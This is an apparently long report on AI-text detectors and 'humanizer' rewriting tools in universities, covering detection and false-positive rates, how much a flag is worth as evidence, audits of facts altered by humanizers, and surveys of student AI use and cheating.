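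GPTZero did poorly in both tests, and other researchers have had similar results with it. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested detectors on DeepSeek text that had been through a paraphraser's "humanize" mode. Copyleaks caught 71% of the texts, QuillBot's detector 58% and GPTZero 52%. Pangram also cites a study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, in which Pangram's best model was 97% accurate on humanized text and GPTZero 46%. eSchool News (2025) described a study of the same design, which compared five detectors with five people who had long experience of chatbots. In its last phase, the researchers replaced phrases that sounded machine-made with more human ones. Commercial humanizers disguise text more heavily than that, so the 97% may not apply to humanizers in general.

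Students may not need a humanizer to produce text that detectors miss. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages by 99 authors, on ordinary AI text, and on AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that none of the three missed more than 0.7% of the ordinary AI text, but detection fell sharply on the imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because none of the passages was part human and part machine. This is a strict standard, since a "mixed" verdict would still give an instructor a reason to ask questions. The University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) also reports that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors basically useless.

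Some researchers are trying to build detectors that don't depend on wording, which humanizers change. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a humanized essay still makes the chatbot's points in the same order. It uses a language model to make two altered copies of the text. One keeps the main ideas and strips out the style, for instance by summarising, while the other keeps the style and replaces the ideas with placeholders or a different topic. An existing detector scores the original and both copies, and the method compares the three scores with those of known human and machine texts.

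Bao and colleagues tested a detection method that treats a text's ideas as evidence of AI use. They used 16,000 texts, including student essays, and six kinds of disguise, from human editing to commercial tools. On the disguised texts, their method beat a strong existing detector by 22.3% on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks AI text above human text. But it could make an honest student look guilty if she writes every word herself but takes her outline from a chatbot, which some courses allow.

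### Turnitin's update of August 2025

Neither Karr and colleagues nor Jabarian and Imas tested Turnitin. On 27 August 2025, Turnitin announced a feature for detecting humanized text in a press release that gave no figures for how much humanized text the software catches or how often it flags honest work by mistake. A footnote says the company had trained and tested the feature only in English.

The University of Bristol told staff in *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) that the update's new capability works inside the existing report, with the same highlighting. An instructor therefore has no simple way of knowing whether the new feature produced a particular flag. The university also told staff that they would have to resubmit any essay checked before 27 August to benefit from the update, so an unchanged essay could get a low score one week and a high score the next.

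Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the update against commercial humanizers, so a university has to take its effectiveness on trust. Independent tests of Turnitin have mostly used essays that are part human and part machine. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes one in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University gave Turnitin 81 essays, some entirely human, some entirely from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and the rest mixtures. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. It often overstated the AI share when the true figure was between 15 and 40%, and consistently understated it when the figure was between 70 and 100%.

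The errors were therefore unfair, since they made light users look worse and heavy users look better. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that the scores do rise with the amount of AI text, and that a small set of artificially mixed documents may not resemble what students submit. Both points are reasonable, but a university that sets its disciplinary threshold at a particular percentage is relying on the exact number, which Atamhenwan found unreliable.

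Detectors did worse in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts*, where Turnitin classified 61% of texts correctly and Originality.ai 69%. Most of the errors came from hybrid texts, of which Turnitin recognised 31% and Originality.ai 2%. Both were also less accurate on longer texts, which is surprising because detectors usually do better with more words.

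### How often detectors flag honest writers

The best-known figure on false positives is more than three years old. In July 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays. People writing in a second language often use common words and safe sentence structures, which are easy to predict. The result was a fair warning about the detectors of early 2023, but it is a poor guide to the products universities buy today.

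Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) offer a much better test in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They studied 7,462 applications submitted to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers could safely treat essays from the first three years as human and count any flag on them as a false positive. The essays are personal statements rather than coursework, but they come from real applicants and are far closer to undergraduate essays than chemistry abstracts are.

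Counting only its high-confidence AI verdicts, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of these essays, depending on the year. Pangram flagged at most 0.1%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, were falsely flagged more often than others. With so few false flags, a modest gap between groups would be hard to see, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many first-year undergraduates. Even so, 0.3% is about two hundred times lower than 61%.

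The results are less clear for other products. In the comparison of Turnitin and Originality.ai, Originality.ai seemed to do somewhat worse on texts by people writing in English as a foreign language than on texts by professional authors. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The two groups also differed in professional experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

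For students writing in a second language, the greater risk now probably comes from using AI to edit. They have the most to gain from help with grammar and phrasing, and the Notre Dame test showed that detectors flag polished text very often. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. The gap mostly reflects who used AI, since the same detector had treated the two groups alike before ChatGPT. That programme banned AI, so those flags were fair. On a course that allows AI polishing, the same gap would mean that international students faced more wrongful suspicion than their classmates.

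False-positive rates also depend on what a university counts as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as AI use, Pangram's false positives rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. In 2022, that meant falsely flagging 12% of applicants.

Headers and question text can also affect a detector's verdict. When the researchers removed them before scoring the essays, the verdict changed for 2.7% of the essays, in most cases from AI to not AI. An instructor who uploads an essay with the assignment question still at the top could unknowingly raise the risk of a false flag.

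Other tests on writing from before ChatGPT produced false-positive rates in a similar range, with one exception. At a threshold of 0.5, Jabarian and Imas found rates of zero for Pangram, 0.1% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero. In the Epoch AI test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, more than thirty times its rate in Jabarian and Imas's test. A false-positive rate applies to a particular version of a detector and a particular kind of text, so a university can't assume it will hold for the next version.

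Even when a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.6% for the 495 passages in the Epoch AI test and 1% for the 306 old abstracts at Notre Dame. Atamhenwan used 81 essays in all, only some of them human, so his result can't rule out a false-positive rate of 4% or more. Turnitin's target of under 1% may well be accurate, but his test is too small to confirm it.

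Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions choose the highest false-positive rate they can accept (a "policy cap") and set the detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still missed fewer than 0.4% of the undisguised AI passages. GPTZero could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. Almost all of its scores lie near 0 or 1, so its false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% as the threshold moved from 0.1 to 0.9. A university using GPTZero may therefore be unable to reduce false accusations by changing the threshold and still detect AI text.

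Even rates this low add up over a degree. In the admissions study, an applicant's chance of at least one false flag was close to five times the rate for a single essay, as one would expect if false flags were roughly random. On that basis, a student who submits 40 essays over four years has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 0.1%, 11% if it is 0.3%, and 33% if it is 1%. It isn't irrational for a student who has heard of a classmate's false flag to worry about getting one.

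### What a flag is worth

Humanizers make the flags that detectors still raise weaker evidence of cheating. The miss rates from the Notre Dame test can be used to estimate how much weaker, but the estimate also depends on how many students cheat and how many of those use a humanizer.

Suppose that 1,000 students each hand in an essay and that chatbots drafted 200 of the essays. Suppose also that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 800 honest essays, the upper limit of Turnitin's target, and misses AI-drafted essays at the rates Karr and colleagues measured for Pangram on recent abstracts, 13.5% before humanizing and 96.6% after. The assumed 20% share of AI-drafted essays is high but plausible. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written, and that figure excludes any its software missed.

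If nobody uses a humanizer, the detector flags 173 of the 200 AI-drafted essays and 8 honest ones, so about 96% of its flags are correct. If every cheating student uses one, the detector flags only about 7 AI-drafted essays and the same 8 honest ones, so about 46% of its flags are correct. An instructor who acted on every flag would then accuse more innocent students than guilty ones.

| Share of cheating students who humanize | AI-drafted essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are right |
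|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 8 | 96% |
| Half | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Nine in ten | 23 | 8 | 75% |
| All | 7 | 8 | 46% |

Doing the same arithmetic with odds shows why this happens. Before anyone looks at a score, the odds that an essay is AI-drafted are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by the rate at which the detector flags AI-drafted essays, divided by the rate at which it flags honest ones. Without humanizers, that is 86.5% divided by 1%, or 86.5, which raises the odds to about 22 to 1. With humanizers, it is 3.4% divided by 1%, or 3.4, which raises the odds to only 0.85 to 1, so a flagged essay is slightly more likely to be honest than AI-drafted.

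The middle rows of the table are more relevant today than the last row. When half of the cheating students use a humanizer, the detector catches only about half as many of them, but 92% of its flags are still right. The flags become unreliable only once nearly every cheating student has found a humanizer that works. Until then, the main effect is unfairness among cheating students, since the university punishes those who didn't know about humanizers or didn't bother to use them.

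The example also depends heavily on the assumed 1% false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, about the highest that Isley and colleagues found for Pangram's AI verdict, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 800 honest essays on average. Nearly 90% of its flags would be right even if every cheating student used a humanizer. A university could therefore still trust the flags, but the detector would catch only 7 of the 200 cheating students.

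Permitted polishing, by contrast, increases the number of flags. Suppose that 100 of the 800 honest students used AI to improve their English, as their course allows, and that the detector flags 80% of them, as Pangram did with the polished abstracts. That adds about 80 wrong flags. Even if nobody uses a humanizer, about a third of all flags would then fall on students who followed the rules. The instruction in the Notre Dame test allowed more rewriting than most students would ask for, so the real figure should be lower. But in such a course, the detector wrongly flags more students who used AI as allowed than students who used none.

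Humanizers also make a low score weaker evidence of honest work. When no one disguises AI text, only about 3% of the unflagged essays in the example are AI-drafted, so a clean report counts in favor of a student under suspicion. If every cheating student uses a humanizer, that share rises to almost 20%. This is practically the same as the share in the whole class, so a clean report gives the instructor almost no evidence that the student wrote the essay.

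The instructor can also read the essay herself. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI one more suspicious about 70% of the time. When they leaned towards AI, they were right in 68% of cases, so an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. If an instructor's suspicion is as informative and is independent of the detector's verdict, a flag and a suspicion together would bring the odds that a student cheated to a little under 2 to 1 when every cheating student uses a humanizer. More than a third of the students accused on that basis would be innocent, and the true share is probably higher, because readers and detectors tend to react to the same habits of style.

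## Audits of what rewriting does to a text

A humanizer can change more than an essay's wording. Karr and colleagues, whose humanized abstracts got past two detectors about 96% of the time, did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning. They warn that a low detector score doesn't show that a text is good. Two other studies examined the rewritten text. One counted altered facts, and the other read the output and judged its quality.

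### Numbers, names and quotations

Public leaderboards that rank humanizers usually use embedding similarity to measure whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Changing a small detail barely affects the similarity, so a humanizer could change 1867 to 1876 and still score well.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that picks out the numbers, names and quotations in the original and looks for each one in the rewrite. A number or date counts as kept if its value is the same, so "$1.9 billion" may become "1,900 million". The name of a person or organisation counts as kept if the surname, a standard abbreviation or another distinctive part of it survives. A quotation of three words or more has to reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. The program counts an item as altered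 if it is either wrong or missing.

The researchers ran the program on the October 2026 round of the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a leaderboard that publishes each tool's rewrites of the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles. The round covered 11 commercial tools, which produced 363 rewrites. Twenty of the original texts contained at least one item to check, and the tools altered at least one item in 35 to 65% of those 20, depending on the tool. In the September round, which used different texts, the range was 19 to 50%.

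The 11 tools did worst with quotations, rewording or dropping about 90% of them, compared with 12% of the numbers and 14% of the names. But only six of the 15 quotations in the 20 texts were statements by named people, all in two news articles. The other nine included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a humanizer can reword without making anything false. When Wang and colleagues left quotations out, the tools altered a number or name in 11 to 58% of the texts that had any, and ten of the 11 did so in more than 20%.

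The audit is good evidence that humanizers alter facts, but 20 texts per tool are too few to show reliably which tool is worst. A tool that altered something in 7 of its 20 texts could plausibly have a true rate of 18% to 57%, and a tool that altered something in 13 could plausibly have a rate of 43% to 82%.

The program also makes mistakes. No human checked its work, but an AI system that audited 20 rewrites agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the program had reported. Two of the other five were exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". The program misses some real changes too. In one text, the advice to rest two or three days before an event became "take it easy the day before", but the program counted the number 2 as kept because the rewrite mentioned "a second ride" elsewhere.

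Wang and colleagues also tested a humanizer that anyone can download, using passages based on US government prose. Its instructions require it to keep every fact, number, name and quotation. It lost at most 3% of the numbers and about 1% of the names, far less than the commercial tools lost on their texts. Yet it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, most of which were statements by named people. This is apparently because the tool is built to reword every sentence.

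### Damage to the prose

Masrour and colleagues read several samples from each of the 19 tools and sorted the tools into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the output was, ignoring how well it evaded detectors. The eight tools in the top tier kept the original's tone and vocabulary. The four in the middle tier kept the message but made the writing worse, in one case turning university-level prose into middle-school prose. The seven in the bottom tier often garbled sentences, added nonsense or distorted the meaning.

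One sample cited a made-up source, "(Westwood, 2013)", in a sentence about community service. Another contained a row of question marks in brackets. A third ended a sentence about schoolwork with "CGSizeMake pp 18-23", which looks like a piece of code followed by a page reference.

To check their tiers, the researchers took 25 samples per tool and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the original or the humanized version was more fluent. It rated the humanized version more fluent 26% of the time for the top tier, 15% for the middle tier and under 3% for the bottom tier. By this measure, even the top-tier tools usually made the writing less fluent, although GPT-4o may be biased towards chatbot prose.

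The researchers worked for Pangram, so they had a reason to want humanizers to look bad, and sorting samples by hand leaves plenty of room for judgement. But journalists found similar variation. *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?* reports that some of the ten tools SlashGear tried produced reasonably human-sounding writing and others produced "unreadable gobbledegook".

Pangram's *AI Humanizers* (2026) gives more examples, without naming the tools. One tool removed every hyphen, so the dates of a French war in Mexico changed from "1861-1867" to "1861, 1867", which reads as two separate years. Another reworded a European official's statement but left it in quotation marks. The same tool called the boxer Justin Juuko a two-time world champion, which he never was. Pangram, a detector company, picked these examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

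### Whether better disguise costs accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested whether tools that hide a text's origin better also get more facts wrong, since both could result from changing more of the text. They compared the share of items each tool kept with its average score from seven commercial detectors, where 0 means judged AI and 1 means judged human. The correlation was −0.46, meaning that tools with more human scores tended to keep fewer items, but the plausible range ran from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes no relationship. The tool whose output scored as most human altered something in 13 of the 20 texts, while the two easiest to detect altered something in 11 and 9. With only 11 tools, the study can't rule out a moderate link, but it does show that tools that are easy to detect can still introduce errors.

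Pangram (2025) argues that fluent output is easier for its detector to catch, and that most of the humanized text it misses is so garbled that a reader would notice. Its results only partly support this. In August 2025 the detector caught every text from four of the top-tier tools, and its lowest detection rate, 90.3%, was for Undetectable AI, a bottom-tier tool. But it also caught every text from Ghost AI, another bottom-tier tool.

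### Detectors trained on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues also trained two detectors, one of them partly on humanized text. The humanized text made up only 0.68% of that detector's training data, so they repeated it 18 times to give it more weight. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written essays. The detector trained without humanized text caught 95.7% of the humanized AI essays, and the other caught 98.3%. GPTZero caught 60%.

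The benefit looks much larger at the detectors' default thresholds, where the extra training raised the catch rate from 73% to 97%. But it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 3.4%, so much of the apparent gain came from flagging text more readily. When the researchers trained on output from all three tiers of humanizer, false positives rose to 6%. A detector trained on badly garbled text may flag clumsy writing, including the work of many honest students.

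The team then built a humanizer to beat its own detector, which still caught 93.2% of the resulting texts. That result was encouraging in January 2025, but the Notre Dame test later showed that a newer Pangram detector could miss nearly everything.

Rewriting also removes watermarks, statistical patterns that an AI company can build into a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. When Masrour and colleagues put text with Google's SynthID watermark through a research paraphrasing model, the detection rate fell from 87.6% to 5.4%, about the rate at which the software flags text with no watermark.

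Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on the 92 government passages. Each passage had a human original, a machine-like AI version and humanized rewrites, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a topic. The researchers asked Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question, who had produced each text. Given one original and one humanized passage, Jev would rate the humanized one as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time. Four older detectors, all designed to detect AI text, would do so 65 to 69% of the time.

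Jev is still far from usable in a misconduct case. At a threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written. At a threshold that flagged only 5% of the originals, it detected 57% of the humanized passages. Some of the government authors may have used AI, which would make Jev's false alarm rate look higher than it is.

Humanizing also made texts harder for one detector to detect but easier for two others. It lowered Jev's success rate from 94% to 86% and raised that of the two detectors that rely on predictability from about 55% to between 65% and 69%.

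### Two verdicts on Undetectable AI

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after Undetectable AI had rewritten them. Yet in the October leaderboard data, Undetectable AI's output had the lowest average human score of the 11 tools, 0.13.

One figure is a share of texts and the other an average score, but that difference can't explain the conflict. If human scores average 0.13, at most about a quarter of them can be 0.5 or higher, so at least about three-quarters of the verdicts must have leaned towards AI. No detector on the leaderboard can have behaved as Pangram did at Notre Dame, where its AI score for humanized text averaged at most 0.04. That corresponds to a human score of about 0.96, and one such detector among the seven would have raised the average to almost 0.14 even if the other six had given zero.

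AI Humanizer Benchmarks, a different leaderboard with a very similar name, ranks Undetectable AI second of seven tools in *Best AI Humanizer* (2026) and gives it a score of 82% for getting past detectors. The page names no author and reads like an advert for its top-ranked tool, GPTHuman, so its figures deserve little weight.

| Source | Date | Result for Undetectable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | August 2025 | Pangram's detector caught 90.3% of its output |
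| Karr and colleagues | August 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero each flagged under 4% |
| AI Humanizer Benchmarks | September 2026 | 82% score for getting past detectors |
| Leaderboard data in Wang and colleagues | October 2026 | Average human score of 0.13 from seven detectors |

Genre is one possible explanation, since Karr and colleagues used only academic abstracts and the leaderboard used a mixture of texts. Pangram's results on abstracts vary a lot. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram missed 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, with no humanizer involved. It missed about four in five of one language model's rewrites. But in the Notre Dame test, Pangram caught most of the AI abstracts before Undetectable AI rewrote them, so genre alone did not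 prevent detection.

A humanizer's settings may also affect how it changes a text. Undetectable AI lets users choose the kind of text they want, and Karr and colleagues used one combination of settings throughout. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared settings, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The detectors had also changed. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) released version 3.3, which it said caught twice as many commercially humanized texts. Doubling a catch rate of about 3% would still have left most of them undetected, but Pangram 4 was a bigger update. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that the company puts the new version's catch rate at 98.83% across 13 humanizers. Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September, so any October test that included its detector may well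 have used version 4.

General improvement in detectors can't be the whole explanation, because the same seven detectors gave nine of the other ten tools an average human score of 0.60 or more. Something about Undetectable AI in particular must have made it easier to catch. The most likely explanations seem to be that detectors had been trained to recognise its output, that the tool had changed, or both. Undetectable AI advertises more than 22 million users, which makes it an obvious product for detector companies to train against. In early 2025, Masrour and colleagues described its output as elementary-school writing with typos, but in October 2026 it altered only 5 of 56 numbers and 1 of 23 names, fewer than most of its rivals.

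The 0.13 may also be wrong, because Wang and colleagues took the detector scores from the leaderboard and didn't run the seven detectors themselves.

Like a false-positive rate, a humanizer's test result holds only for particular versions of the software and one kind of text. Epoch AI notes that companies can update detectors without notice, so it limited its own tests to the versions available in June 2026. A university that quotes a miss rate should include the version and month tested.

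Detector updates also weaken sellers' guarantees. Undetectable AI promises to refund the cost of rewriting a text that is flagged as "not human", but an essay that passes in October may be flagged in December if the university checks it again with updated software. The reassurance buyers get at the time of purchase is often worth little too, because it usually comes from the seller's own detector.

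### What the student hands in

The commercial tools in the October data altered about 13% of dates, figures and names. If the student's 1,500-word history essay contains 20 of these, two or three would come back wrong or missing. Some of these changes would be harmless omissions, and a tool as careful as the open humanizer would probably change none of the 20. But she may not notice an error, because she didn't write the essay. The student who wrote her own essay and humanized it out of fear can at least compare the result with her draft.

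Altered quotations are more dangerous. If a humanizer rewords a historian's sentence but leaves the quotation marks in place, the essay credits a real person with words they never wrote. An instructor who looks up the passage will find the mistake without a detector. An invented source is worse still, because it is the kind of supporting evidence that the University of Melbourne tells its staff to look for. The humanizer may lower the essay's detector score while giving the instructor better grounds for an accusation, even if the student wrote every word of the original.

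Instructors should be more careful with odd phrasing. Pangram calls out-of-place synonyms "tortured phrases" and gives the example of a student essay that mentioned "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr.", but it warns that such phrases are also common in the writing of people who use English as a second language. Factual errors are easier to handle fairly, because an instructor can check a quotation or a date against its source and take marks off if it is wrong, without proving how the mistake got there.

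## Surveys of student use and motives

It is hard to find out how many students humanize their essays. Surveys show that nearly all students now use AI and that far fewer hand in text it has written, but no large survey seems to have asked whether they disguise that text. Headlines often combine all three behaviors, so a student who asked a chatbot to explain inflation is counted with one who had it write her essay.

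### From using AI to handing in its text

In December 2025 the polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK for HEPI and weighted their answers to match the wider student population. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024. That figure counts anyone who chose at least one of nine uses, including searching the internet with AI. The most common uses were having a concept explained (61%) and summarising an article (49%).

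Other surveys give similar totals. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites an Inside Higher Ed survey of 1,038 American students, 85% of whom used generative AI for coursework. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) cites a Digital Education Council survey with more than 45,000 responses from 35 countries. The total is lower in Wonkhe's *Appendix* (2026), part of a British higher education site's research on student learning. HEPI's long list of examples probably reminded students of uses they would otherwise have forgotten or not thought worth mentioning. In Wonkhe's research, 57% of students who very often found their course stimulating had used AI on assessed work, compared with 74% of those who rarely found it stimulating.

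Far fewer students say they hand in AI text. HEPI asked about this, as did Inside Higher Ed in a poll described by Michigan Public (2026). Dartmouth (2026) surveyed its own undergraduates and a national US sample, and Packback's *Generation AI* reports on students who use its teaching software.

| Source | Sample | What students reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates, December 2025 | Have ever put AI-generated text directly into assessed work | 12% |
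| Dartmouth | 1,003 US college students, September 2026 | Copy and paste AI text with little editing | 8% |
| Michigan Public | US undergraduates, July 2025 | Use AI to write full essays | 19% |
| Packback | Nearly 700 college students, January 2026 | Always or often use AI to write a full assignment | About 5% |

Much of the difference between the surveys comes from how they worded the question. Packback's 5% covers only students who do it always or often, and 80% said they never do. That leaves about 20% who have done it at least occasionally, close to the Inside Higher Ed figure. By their own account, roughly one American student in five has had AI write a whole assignment, and perhaps one in ten hands in AI text almost unchanged.

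HEPI's 2026 report says that the share of students who put AI text directly into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. But The Cheat Sheet's *88% of Students Say They Use Generative AI on Academic Work* gives HEPI's 2025 figure as 18%. In the 2026 report, the 18% for that year belongs to a different answer, AI text that the student then edited with a digital tool. Comparing The Cheat Sheet's 18% with HEPI's 12% for 2026 would make direct copying appear to have fallen by a third.

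Handing in AI text doesn't always break a rule. In the HEPI survey, 15% of students considered it acceptable to include AI text directly, and some courses now expect students to use AI. A YouGov survey came closer to measuring deliberate misconduct. According to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 41% to 58% of students who had used AI to create graded work called that use unacceptable, depending on how they had used it. If the same held for the one in five American students who have had AI write an assignment, about one in ten of all American students would have done so while believing it was wrong.

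The surveys have even less on disguising AI-generated text. HEPI's closest answer option is "Used AI to generate text and edited with a digital tool", which 17% of students chose. That tool could as easily be a grammar checker as a humanizer. A better question would name humanizers and ask what the student put into them, because some students run their own writing through these tools. Until a survey asks this, the share of humanizer users who are disguising a chatbot's essay will remain unknown.

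### The reasons students give

HEPI asked students what makes them more likely to use AI for their studies. The most common answers were improving the quality of their work (47%) and saving time (45%). These are reasons for using AI in general, including for tasks such as making notes clearer. Packback asked why students take shortcuts. The reasons given were a lack of time (46%), not knowing enough about the topic (43%) and a lack of interest in it (42%).

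IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that students surveyed at Middlebury College in the United States who hand whole tasks to AI typically do so when they are overloaded. In Wonkhe's research, 40% of AI users who qualified for a bursary called deadlines and time pressure a major factor in how they used it, compared with 17% of other AI users. Many students with less money work alongside their degree, so the same rule on AI use is harder for some of them to follow. Wonkhe also found that 13.8% of students who were rarely stimulated by their course used AI for drafting and writing, compared with 6.0% of those who were stimulated very often.

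Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor in an interview for the university that students at selective institutions feel they need perfect marks for internships and graduate school. A chatbot can spare them an all-nighter. Wonkhe found that better-off students worry more about competition. Among students who didn't qualify for means-tested funding, 62% agreed that avoiding AI puts them at a competitive disadvantage, compared with 45% of those who did.

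Some students don't know whether their use of AI counts as cheating. *Making AI work for students* (2026), research by the regulator, the Office for Students, with Advance HE, reports that students are often unclear about whether and how they may use AI in assessed work. The research explored opinions and practices, and its sample of 91 students is too small to estimate how many cheat. *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026), a small survey of 151 students, found that 43.7% weren't sure whether their AI use complied with the rules.

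Clear rules seem to go with less misconduct. Quetext's *Writing Integrity Report* states that students given clear guidance were about a third as likely to submit AI work as their own as students given none. Quetext sells a detector, and the comparison doesn't show that the guidance caused the difference, since careful students may be more likely to notice and remember it. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which, similarly, most students used AI as a shortcut unless their professors steered them towards more thoughtful uses.

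Fear of accusation is widespread, and it is the motive most likely to lead an honest student to a humanizer. In the HEPI survey, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. That figure covers fair accusations as well as false ones. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* reports that 52% of 2,373 students surveyed named being accused "when I did nothing wrong" as a cause of stress. Packback found that nearly three in four students were at least moderately concerned about a false accusation, and more than 40% called it a major concern.

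A few interviews show how students respond to the fear found in the surveys. One student told Wonkhe that she had stopped using semicolons in case a detector took them for AI. She was changing her own prose by hand to look less like a machine's, which humanizers are sold to do automatically. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools that scan their work and let them rewrite passages a detector might flag.

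Many students believe that their classmates cheat. In Dartmouth's national sample, 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did. Seven in ten said that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did. In HEPI's British survey, only 14% chose "because other students use AI" as a reason for using it. Students may be more willing to admit to feeling pressure than to name it as their reason, or the pressure may be weaker in Britain.

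Dartmouth's researchers take the gap between 8% and 50% as a sign that students overestimate each other's AI use, and suggest that universities publish the real figures to ease the pressure. That would help if the 8% is accurate. But the gap would also appear if students judged their classmates fairly accurately and underreported their own use, in which case publishing the 8% would reassure students with a number that is too low.

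### Why students' own answers are too low

Students understate cheating partly because they don't want to admit it and partly because they don't always recognise it. *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) found signs of this reluctance even where students had little to lose. Writing ranked lower when students picked their uses of AI from a list than when they described them in their own words. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students surveyed admitted to plagiarising with AI, but only one agreed to an interview about it.

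When Times Higher Education published *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, one reader asked whether anything had verified the answers. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet argues that surveys undercount cheating by a factor of as much as 2.5 or 3. Applied to HEPI's 12%, that would give 30 to 36%. But the newsletter takes the ratio from one of its own earlier issues, and there is no strong reason to expect a ratio from one kind of cheating or survey to apply to another.

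According to College Board's *Faculty Express Near-Universal Concern That Student AI Use Undermines Original Writing* (2026), 74% of more than 3,000 American faculty members reported students using AI to write essays. This figure doesn't measure how many students do so, because a teacher with 100 students would presumably say yes if she suspected five of them.

Indirect questioning deals with students' reluctance to confess by making it impossible to tell what any one student has done. In a common version, the list experiment, researchers show half the students four harmless statements, such as "I missed a lecture this term", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I handed in AI-written work when it wasn't allowed". If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.19, about 9% of students must have counted the fifth statement, because it is the only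 difference between the lists.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add noise to every student's answer. If answers typically vary by about one statement from student to student, a list experiment with 1,000 students has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An estimate of 9% would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. HEPI's survey is far too small for this method.

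Chirikov's survey was large enough for indirect questioning. He and researchers from Cornell University and the University of Technology Sydney analysed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI. The team estimated indirectly that at least 9% of these users, or about 6% of all students, had cheated with it. The rate rose from 7% among monthly users to 26% among daily users. Chirikov told Kapoor that he doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

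Chirikov calls the 9% estimate conservative. An indirect question makes it easier for students to be honest, but they often don't know that what they did was forbidden. The team collected the answers in the spring of 2024, and Chirikov says the survey feels like it comes "from a past life already". The estimate is best read as a minimum for that year. It does not measure how many students disguised AI text, though Chirikov mentions humanizers as one reason that detecting AI will be a "never-ending battle".

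### Counting the essays instead

Software can estimate the amount of AI text in submitted work without relying on students' honesty. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4% of submissions at American institutions scored above 80% on its AI measure, roughly double the share in the UK and Australia. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), half of the work Turnitin checked showed some sign of AI writing.

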